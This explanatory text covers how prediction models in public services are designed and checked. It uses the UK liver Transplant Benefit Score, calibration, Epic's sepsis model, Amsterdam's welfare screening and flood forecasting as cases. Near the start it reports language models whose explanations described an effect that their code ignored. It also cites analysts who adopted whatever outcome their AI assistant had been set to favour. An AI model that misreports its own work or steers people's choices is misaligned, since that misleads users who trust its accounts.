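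Language models might choose the target themselves, or at least warn people about a bad one. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested this with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked each model to write code to predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each data set, some people had received help that changed their outcomes, as housing did for some of Allegheny County's applicants. The right target was a person's outcome without help, so the code had to account for the effects of past decisions.

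| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

These are the shares of answers with suitable code when the request gave no hint. They rose to between 99% and 100% when the request specified the target, the method and the assumption behind it. The newer models nearly always succeeded with only a plain description of the help and of how the agency would use the predictions. On this task, people could therefore contribute as little as a paragraph, but someone has to know to include that description.

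In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers to the request without hints, the explanation covered the effect of past decisions on the outcomes, but the code did not account for it. A careful analyst could catch the mismatch by reading the explanation, but analysts may not be careful enough. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned the analysts' AI assistant to favour.

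This was also a favourable test, because the researchers had decided what the right target was and the fix was technical. Whether the target should be avoidable hospital stays or chronic illness depends on what the care program is for, so there is no correct answer to check that choice against.

People can choose badly what a system should predict. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used health tools by how accurately they predicted it. A warning from a language model about unequal access to care would have improved on that practice, but the developer would still have had to decide whether to accept it, and the hospital would have been accountable to patients for the result.

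### Measuring outcomes independently

Hospital bills, arrests and children's removals into foster care all depend partly on what an organisation decided to do. To find out how much such records limit a system, researchers need outcomes measured the same way for everyone, whatever the organisation did.

For the care program, an insurer could invite a random sample of its members, including those who made no claims, for a health check with blood tests. Researchers could then compare the results with scores from a cost model, an illness model and a language model that reads the full notes. If all three models underestimated how sick the same people were, the records would probably lack the necessary information, and a better algorithm would not supply it. If the language model identified sick people whom the other two missed, the problem would be how those two models used the records.

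Togo would need a survey that visits homes without phones. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but they postponed it indefinitely because of a new wave of COVID-19. To estimate the share of poor people a scheme misses to within about five percentage points, researchers need about 385 poor households. If 29% of households are poor, a simple random sample of about 1,330 households would include that many. The sample would need to be larger if interviewers visited only a few villages.

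The invented city could do something similar by interviewing a random sample of its housing applicants a year later. It would find people who had slept in cars and never appeared in the shelter records. The interviews couldn't show how the tenants of its 100 flats would have fared without a flat. The city would need a comparison group for that, ideally chosen by lottery among applicants with similar claims to a place.

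## How design choices change who receives a donated liver

The UK's liver transplant system has nearly the kind of outcome data that the invented city lacks. A national registry records when people on the waiting list die, and deaths depend much less on officials' decisions than hospital bills or arrests do. Even with these records, design choices in a model can move livers from one group of patients to another. The Transplant Benefit Score, in use since 20 March 2018, is a well-documented case because NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it, publishes many of its working papers.

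Before 2018, a liver went first to the transplant centre covering the area where the donor died, which generally chose a patient by need. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the agency set up a working group in 2013 to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by how much longer they could expect to live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

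### Two survival models and a subtraction

The score combines two models. The first, M1, estimates a patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant. The second, M2, estimates the same patient's survival after receiving the liver on offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as the difference between the two over five years. In symbols,

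score = ∫₀⁵ [S₂(t) − S₁(t)] dt,

where S₁(t) is the chance of being alive t years from now without a transplant and S₂(t) is the chance with one. The result is the number of extra days the patient can expect to live within the next five years, or 1,826 days. Someone who could expect 400 of those days without a transplant and 1,500 with one would score 1,100.

When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the patients with a compatible blood group and weight, and the agency offers the liver to the one with the highest score. The inputs include 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to the website agediscrimination.info. Transplant centres supply the patients' details and must keep them up to date, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains.

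M1 has a selective labels problem, because nobody learns how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant. During the years the data cover, doctors generally gave livers to the patients in most need, so simply dropping those patients from the day of their operation would have made survival on the waiting list look too high. The analysts therefore gave extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting, much as Allegheny County did with people who had not received housing. This weighting made the estimates less certain.

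The score covers only some donated livers. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists the patients who are offered livers before the score is used, including those who will die soon without a transplant and those who also need a new heart, lungs or intestine. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, not from brain death, the local centre still chooses who gets the liver. Surgeons can also turn down an offer. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers that NHS Blood and Transplant had offered to patients named by the score, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors, according to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

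### What a five-year limit does

Suppose a younger patient would live 2 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while an older patient would live 1 year without and 8 with. If the designers count only the first five years, the younger patient gains 3 years (5 − 2) and the older one gains 4 (5 − 1), so the older patient gets the liver. If they count whole lifetimes, the gains are 23 years and 7, so the younger patient gets it.

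| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| No limit | 23 | 7 |

The predictions are the same in every row. The example exaggerates the effect because it treats lifespans as certain. If each patient faced a constant risk of death that gave the same average lifespans, the five-year gains would be 2.70 and 2.72 years, and the older patient would be ahead by about ten days.

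Researchers examined the effect on real patients using some synthetic data and the records of 1,808 people assessed by Scotland's transplant unit in Edinburgh. The younger and older patients were equally ill by the usual blood-test measure of liver disease, but they received very different scores.

| Median prediction, in days out of 1,826 | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
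| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days between the groups, because most people in both live for most of the five years. Nearly all of the gap in scores therefore comes from M1. The designers meant the score to combine a patient's need with how much a transplant would help, but the difference between these two groups reflects almost entirely predicted need. The score doesn't count any extra decades a 30-year-old might live after the fifth year.

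There are good reasons to limit how far ahead the forecasts look, though. 25-year forecasts would have to rely on data from patients who had operations decades ago, when care was different. Ranking by whole lifetimes would also put many people in their sixties behind younger patients who could safely wait. In the example, if a second suitable liver arrived after 18 months, giving the first to the older patient would save both, while giving it to the younger one would let the older one die. That argument is weaker if older patients keep joining the list and the younger patient never reaches the top.

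### Fewer deaths on the list, and a dispute about age

The main evidence in the score's favour is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing patients before and after the change. Over the same period, survival from the date of listing improved and survival after transplant got no worse.

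The comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A national list replaced regional ones on the same day, which could have saved lives under almost any ranking. The improvement also looks less certain over a longer period. In the agency's ninety-month review, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The agency suspended named offers for more than three months, and four centres temporarily closed.

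Livers also moved from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the list became similar across ages. That can reasonably be called fair, since older patients had been more likely to die waiting. But the Edinburgh figures support the complaint that the score was unfair to younger patients. An older patient whose disease was too mild to meet the normal standard for joining the list could still score high enough to be likely to get an offer, while many younger patients had to become urgently ill first. The severity scores used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries favoured neither age group.

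The Edinburgh study found that it was hard, but not impossible, for younger patients to score high enough for priority. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. That claim is too strong as a general rule. But AI Snake Oil is right that people can see how the score affects a patient without understanding its internal workings.

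Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) took the dispute to *The Lancet* in a letter, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They reported implausible results from the score and argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis for its decisions. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded that July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, and the critics answered in the same issue under the same title (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023). Ian Rowe, one of the critics, and Varuna Aluvihare, who signed the response, had both served on the small working group that revised the score.

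### Which year a new patient belongs to

The agency set up that working group after a meeting in November 2019, partly because few offers were going to people with liver cancer. The group found that, in the year it studied, these patients made up 21% of the list but received 12% of the livers.

One cause was an obscure choice about registration years. Survival on the waiting list changes over time, so M1 included the year each patient registered. The original data ended in 2012, so a patient who joined in 2018 had no matching year. The designers had the program treat every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year available, which was 2006, or 2009 for cancer patients. When the statisticians tried other years, estimated survival changed greatly, and it changed differently for patients with and without cancer.

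M1 is a Cox model, a standard method for survival data. It starts with a survival curve for a reference patient, S₀(t), and raises it to a power r, the patient's risk relative to that reference:

S₁(t) = S₀(t)ʳ.

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year on the list if the program assigns them to 2006. If similar patients who registered in another year died at half the rate, assigning the patient to that year sets r to 0.5 and raises the chance to 0.8^0.5, or 89%. The patient is no healthier but gets a lower score, because they now seem to need a liver less. Cancer patients have their own version of M1, so changing the year can also raise or lower the whole group's scores relative to everyone else's.

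To find out who would gain, the statisticians took 1,194 real registrations and 559 donors from April 2018 to March 2019 and simulated the allocation 14 times with different versions of the score. NHS Blood and Transplant published the results in a companion paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*. These are some of them:

| Version | Deaths, or removals as too ill | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Expected patient-years |
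|---|---|---|---|
| 1: existing score | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| 4: newer data, earliest year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 5: newer data, latest year | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| 6: newer data for cancer patients only, earliest year | 49 | 2% | 4,129 |
| 11: newer data, survival curves from published studies | 49 | 17% | 3,833 |
| 14: recommended version | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Versions 4 and 5 differ only in the year the program assigned new patients to. A cancer patient ranked first for 15 livers when the program used the earliest year and for 116 when it used the latest.

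That year, 61 people actually died or became too ill, but the simulation of the existing score produced only 49 such cases, so it left out something important, perhaps the offers that surgeons turned down. Its death counts are therefore more useful for comparing versions than for predicting how many people any version would save.

### How the working group chose

The group judged the versions on who would receive livers as well as on survival. It rejected four versions because cancer patients ranked first for less than 10% of livers, and two more because cancer patients ranked first for a share of livers that exceeded their share of the waiting list. It then rejected three others because they had more deaths or fewer patient-years. That left version 9, which assigned new patients to the earliest period. The group found this counter-intuitive, and doctors thought the survival curves did not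 match what they saw in their patients.

Part of the problem was that nearly everyone has had a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so there was little data for the other three years that the score counts. The group replaced the registry's baseline curves with ones built from published studies. For cancer patients, it used the survival of people whom doctors had considered potentially suitable for a transplant but who never had one. For other patients, it applied published short-term death rates day by day for five years. Both methods are sensible, but an important part of M1 therefore came from experts' judgement about which studies to use.

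The estimate of patient-years also depended on which M1 the statisticians used to estimate survival on the waiting list. To compare all the versions, they used M1 from version 12, which was one of the candidates. By that measure, the recommended version produced 200 fewer patient-years than the existing score, a loss of about 5%, and prevented one more death. With a different M1, the loss might have been larger or smaller. The group accepted the loss in return for what it considered fairer access for cancer patients.

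This correction disadvantaged younger patients because cancer patients tend to be older. The next table shows the share of registered patients in each age group who received one of the livers.

| Age | Patients registered | Received a liver in reality | Received a liver under the recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
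| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |

Some of the difference may come from comparing a simulation with real events. But the results paper noted the shift towards older patients, which it attributed to the higher priority for cancer, and the group recommended the version despite that shift.

The agency updated the score on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in two of its committees, it set the weight on whether a patient without cancer was in hospital to zero, although the statisticians had found that this factor helped to predict survival. The agency thus overrode the model for every patient with a single change to the formula.

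### The scheme in 2026

The score is still in use, but the agency plans to redesign the scheme. During a public review in 2025, charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the agency to reconsider how much weight it gives to age (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that is often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties and that only a transplant can cure.

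The charity PSC Support described the review's draft recommendations that September in its statement *NLOS*. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life and more clinical facts, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a tool for calculating patients' scores and a way to appeal against a patient's priority. The UK already has a national panel that can admit unusual cases to the waiting list, but its approval does not move anyone up the list.

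Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and that Ian Rowe would lead the work to implement it with Lisa Mumford. Rowe, a published critic of the score, is therefore now in charge of replacing it. In July 2026 Mehew and colleagues, two of whom work for the agency, still described the score as the current method. Patients have reason to doubt that a replacement will come quickly, since PSC Support complains that the agency has not made some agreed adjustments after more than five years.

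If a system switched to allocating livers by need, its designers would still have to define need. Need could mean the risk of dying within three months or within five years. The designers would also have to decide how many points to give for a year of exhaustion and itching compared with a higher risk of death.

### When equally good models disagree

The 14 simulations illustrate a more general problem called model multiplicity, in which several models predict about equally well overall but treat the same person differently. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f, and f* the best model anyone has found. The competing models are all those for which

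L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a difference too small to matter or for the data to detect. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model in this set to another, so whoever picks one is making a choice about the people on whom they disagree.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Suppose each makes yes-or-no predictions about the same 1,000 people and gets 800 right, an accuracy of 80%. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 200 people, but disagree on 400 if they have no errors in common.

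Versions 6 and 11 of the liver score both ended the simulated year with 49 deaths or removals. Version 6 ranked a cancer patient first for 13 livers, and version 11 did so for 96. At least 83 of about 556 livers, or 15%, would have had a different person at the top of the list. The versions tied on deaths rather than on predictive accuracy, and version 6 had more patient-years, so this is not a pure case of multiplicity. But an agency that cared only about deaths would have had no reason to prefer either version, and its choice would have decided who got those livers.

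When equally accurate models rank patients differently, designers can average them so that no patient's rank depends on one arbitrary version, although somebody still has to decide which models to include. They can also use a lottery or waiting time to decide who comes first when the models disagree. Or they can choose the model that best serves another aim, such as giving younger patients the best chance. This last option doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is hard to defend an agency that never looks for such a model.

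### Could better AI remove these choices?

Better models and more data would probably settle some of these design choices. How long a patient who joins the list today would survive without a transplant is a factual question, and assigning that patient a registration year of 2006 was a poor way to answer it. A model that read scans, blood tests and clinic notes might predict survival well enough to make the registration year irrelevant. More data would also rule out some of the competing models. But hardly anyone stays on the list for more than two years, so a more powerful model fitted to the same registry would still need assumptions about survival in years three to five. Two powerful models could make different assumptions and fit the known outcomes equally well.

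AI could make the work faster. The working group took about two years to produce its 14 simulations, while a current AI agent with access to the registry could probably run thousands of versions in a few days. It could report which patients gain and lose under each version, and look for ones that save as many lives with a smaller penalty for younger patients. That would be valuable, since the effect on younger patients appeared in the agency's own tables in 2021 and the dispute over it was still going four years later. But faster analysis would not have removed the main delays, such as the 11 months the agency took to put new estimates into use after the statisticians reported.

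Speed also carries a risk, because someone who can test thousands of versions can search for one that favours a preferred group and then present it as the result of the data. An agency could guard against this by publishing its aims, its time limit and the smallest acceptable share for each group before it sees who benefits under each version, and by releasing the results for the versions it rejected. NHS Blood and Transplant did release the results for its rejected versions, so outsiders can see how the choice of year affected the outcome.

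Better forecasts cannot settle whether to count survival over five years or a lifetime, or how large a share of livers cancer patients should have. The agency faced a similar question about hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families had objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults. The agency could not have worked out how much that difference should matter even from a perfect prediction of how long each patient would live.

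## Whether a score stays accurate in a new place or a later year

The designers of the liver score had to decide which past year to assign a new patient to, because survival on the waiting list had changed over time. Any model fitted to past cases has a similar problem, because agencies use it on people who apply later, often in a different town or hospital. Even if the model still ranks those people well, its probabilities may be wrong for nearly all of them.

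### Measuring calibration

Analysts usually start with a calibration curve. They group past cases by predicted risk and plot the share of each group that had the outcome against the group's average prediction. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on a diagonal line. Predictions are too high where the points fall below the line and too low where they fall above it. The same check works for any system that gives probabilities, including a language model that outputs a confidence level.

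Two numbers summarise the curve. Both use log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a probability into a number that can take any value. Analysts fit the equation

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk).

The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analysts fix b at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope is the value of b when they estimate a and b together. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and a slope of 0.63, people with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 20%.

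Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply these measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its ranking was very good (AUC 0.91) and its slope was close to ideal (0.93), but its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. With that intercept, a woman whose predicted risk was 10% had a real risk of about 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, so the error could change which operation a woman has.

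The AUC did not reflect this error, just as it would not change if every score in the housing example were halved. If a hospital starts to receive more difficult cases, everyone's risk may rise together without changing the order of the scores.

A model that ranks people slightly better can be much worse to use. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British heart-disease models on two million patients. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

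### Moving a model to a place with fewer cases

Suppose a model is well calibrated in a city where 10% of people have the outcome, and officials in another city, where the share is only 5%, want to use it. Suppose also that this share, called the base rate, is the only difference, so people who have the outcome look the same in both cities' records, and so do people who don't.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in the first city have the outcome. The model gives 100 of the 1,000 a score of 30%, and 30 of those 100 have the outcome. In the second city, only 50 of every 1,000 people have the outcome. If people with and without the outcome get that score at the same rates as in the first city, it goes to about 15 of the 50 people with the outcome and about 74 of the 950 without it, compared with 30 of 100 and 70 of 900 in the first city. The actual risk for someone with a score of 30% is now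 15 out of 89, or about 17%.

The general rule uses odds, which are p / (1 − p). The odds of the outcome are 1 to 9 in the first city and 1 to 19 in the second, so everyone's odds must be multiplied by 9/19. On the log-odds scale, this subtracts the same amount from every score:

ln(9/19) ≈ −0.75.

| Score in the first city | Correct score in the second city |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
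| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 65% |

If both cities help everyone whose risk is at least 20%, a person with an original score of 30% gets help in the first city but not in the second, where recalibration raises the cutoff to an original score of about 35%. Without recalibration, the second city would help people whose real risk is as low as 11%. Recalibrating doesn't change the order of the scores.

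*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics before laboratory results arrive, offers this correction to hospitals that did not supply its training data. A hospital enters how common resistance is among its own patients, and the tool adjusts each prediction without retraining. The paper states that this assumes resistant infections look the same from one hospital to another, as do non-resistant ones.

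The assumption can fail badly. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper also describes a model for blocked heart arteries. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to build the model and 44% of patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The base-rate rule would have raised every log-odds score in Innsbruck by about 0.56, but the model's predictions there were already too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). The correction would have made them worse, and researchers had to re-estimate the weights on the individual facts.

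A new site therefore needs outcome data from some of its own cases to choose a correction. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* says that adjusting the baseline risk is often enough, but requires individual records of both predictors and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 5% of people have the outcome, meeting that minimum takes a sample of about 4,000.

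It is also unclear how local a correction should be. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A separate correction for each hospital would fit local conditions more closely, but each would be based on fewer cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its information sheet.

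In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Much of the difference came from how sepsis was defined, although people often cite this result as a model failing in a new place. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out alerts that came after clinicians had stepped in. Those alerts are of little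 use to a hospital, because doctors are already treating the patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, where the first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

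| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC of version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients well at all four health systems, but the same score meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. All four systems had trained the model on their own patients, so local training did not remove the need to set thresholds locally. For the same reason, the study can't show how well the model works without local training.

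These results make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians its scores. They assessed 198,494 visits against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under one that public health officials use for surveillance.

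They also warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, however high they set the threshold. The three definitions of sepsis applied to 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of visits, so no single recalibration could make the scores accurate for all of them. A hospital has to choose a definition before it can judge whether its probabilities are accurate.

Adoption of the second version has been slow. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

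### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did. Caseworkers decided which applications to send to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over that first screening. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

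Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and results the city disclosed. In an early test, investigators rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

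The city corrected the model before launch by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the city had not checked for it.

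The live pilot ran from June to August 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better than they were at picking out applications with real problems. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

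A difference in base rates probably explains much of the excess. Lighthouse Reports notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If the base rate fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. This estimate is rough, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate and the 7% is the share they suspected, not the share with confirmed errors. Still, it suggests that the city needed a much higher threshold.

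Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the bias. It is also unclear how much of the new bias was real. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 160 of 800 women and 131 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The pilot gave the city good reason to doubt its correction but was too small to measure the remaining bias precisely.

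Accounts of the pilot differ. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's screening with theirs. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam says the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because they had results broken down by group, though the city ran the calculations for them and could not fully reproduce its own earlier data.

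Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Instead the city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

### Forecasting floods on rivers without gauges

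Flood forecasting is the best example of a task where not every place needs its own calibration. Hydrologists traditionally adjusted a model to each river basin, using long flow records from a gauge on the river. But many rivers, especially in poorer countries, have no gauge.

In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen, Dube and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network on many rivers and used it to forecast floods on others. The network learned from 5,680 gauges, according to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*. For rivers without gauges, its forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as same-day forecasts from GloFAS, the leading global system. Its forecasts of floods of a size that occurs about once in five years were also at least as accurate as existing forecasts of yearly floods. The model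 now supplies free public forecasts in more than 80 countries.

*AIFL* (2026), which describes another global model, reports that networks trained on many basins have outperformed models calibrated region by region. This suggests that a local model can be worse than a general one even where local records exist, because a single river has few extreme floods to learn from.

It helps the network that water follows the same physical laws everywhere, and that weather and terrain data describe much of what makes one basin different from the next. A gauge also measures flow the same way whoever reads it. Sepsis records, by contrast, depend on which tests doctors order, and welfare investigations depend on whom caseworkers suspect, so a model can't learn a single relationship that holds everywhere unless its data also record how those decisions vary from place to place.

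The number of places in the training data also matters. Epic first developed the second version of its sepsis model on data from three health systems, while the flood model used data from thousands of rivers. A sepsis model trained on thousands of hospitals, with details of how each one tests and treats patients, might need much less local adjustment. Researchers could test this by leaving whole hospitals out of the training data and checking whether the model's probabilities are accurate at those hospitals.

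Even the flood models depend on measurements that people collect, because they forecast rivers without gauges using data from rivers that have them. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* recommends wider access to data as the best way to improve forecasts. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) further trains a global model on local records.

### When decisions change the data

Acting on a system's accurate predictions can make them look wrong. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a serious complication without treatment. The hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 20%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 150 patients have the complication that year instead of 300. An analyst who compares the predictions with the outcomes, without accounting for treatment, lowers the scores from 30% to 15%. All 1,000 patients then fall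 below the threshold, the hospital stops treating them, and 300 have the complication the next year.

In this example the analyst lowers the log-odds by about 0.89. A similar correction was right in the second city, where the outcome really was rarer. The calibration curve would look much the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know why the outcome was less common. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* shows that the problem is harder when doctors treat only some patients, because treatment then depends on the same facts that predict the outcome.

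Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a high score prompts a doctor to order them, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert appears correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. That makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

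Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids both effects, but this is only possible before launch. Wong and colleagues could not do the same because their hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. After launch, an agency can record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it. Allegheny County does this by training only on people who did not get housing. An agency can also make some decisions at random, which is easier to defend for a welfare inspection than for sepsis treatment.

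### Monitoring after launch

Health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. There is little evidence about what happens afterwards. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short post on a health-AI website, describes a review of 12 studies of medical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some hospitals may have done routine checks that the studies left out. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting medical AI is often unclear, and uses the Epic model as one example.

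A computer can do some of the monitoring without knowing any outcomes, such as counting daily alerts and comparing new patients' data with the training data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) mentions a new method that automatically detects several kinds of change, including a change in how common a disease is. But the score may still be well calibrated if a hospital starts to see older patients, since the model may already handle age correctly. And if a new treatment halves the risk for the same kinds of patients, the incoming data may not change.

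A program can also estimate the new base rate from the scores alone. It starts with a guess, corrects every score to fit that guess, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the rate settles. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that the method may settle on the wrong rate if the model was already badly calibrated. The method also can't correct a probability of zero, because rescaling zero always gives zero.

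More dependable checks need outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) finds the right log-odds shift from a sample of patients whose outcomes are known, and describes this as a delayed check rather than a real-time one. If a model predicts what will happen within two years, a hospital checking it in December 2026 can use only patients scored by December 2024.

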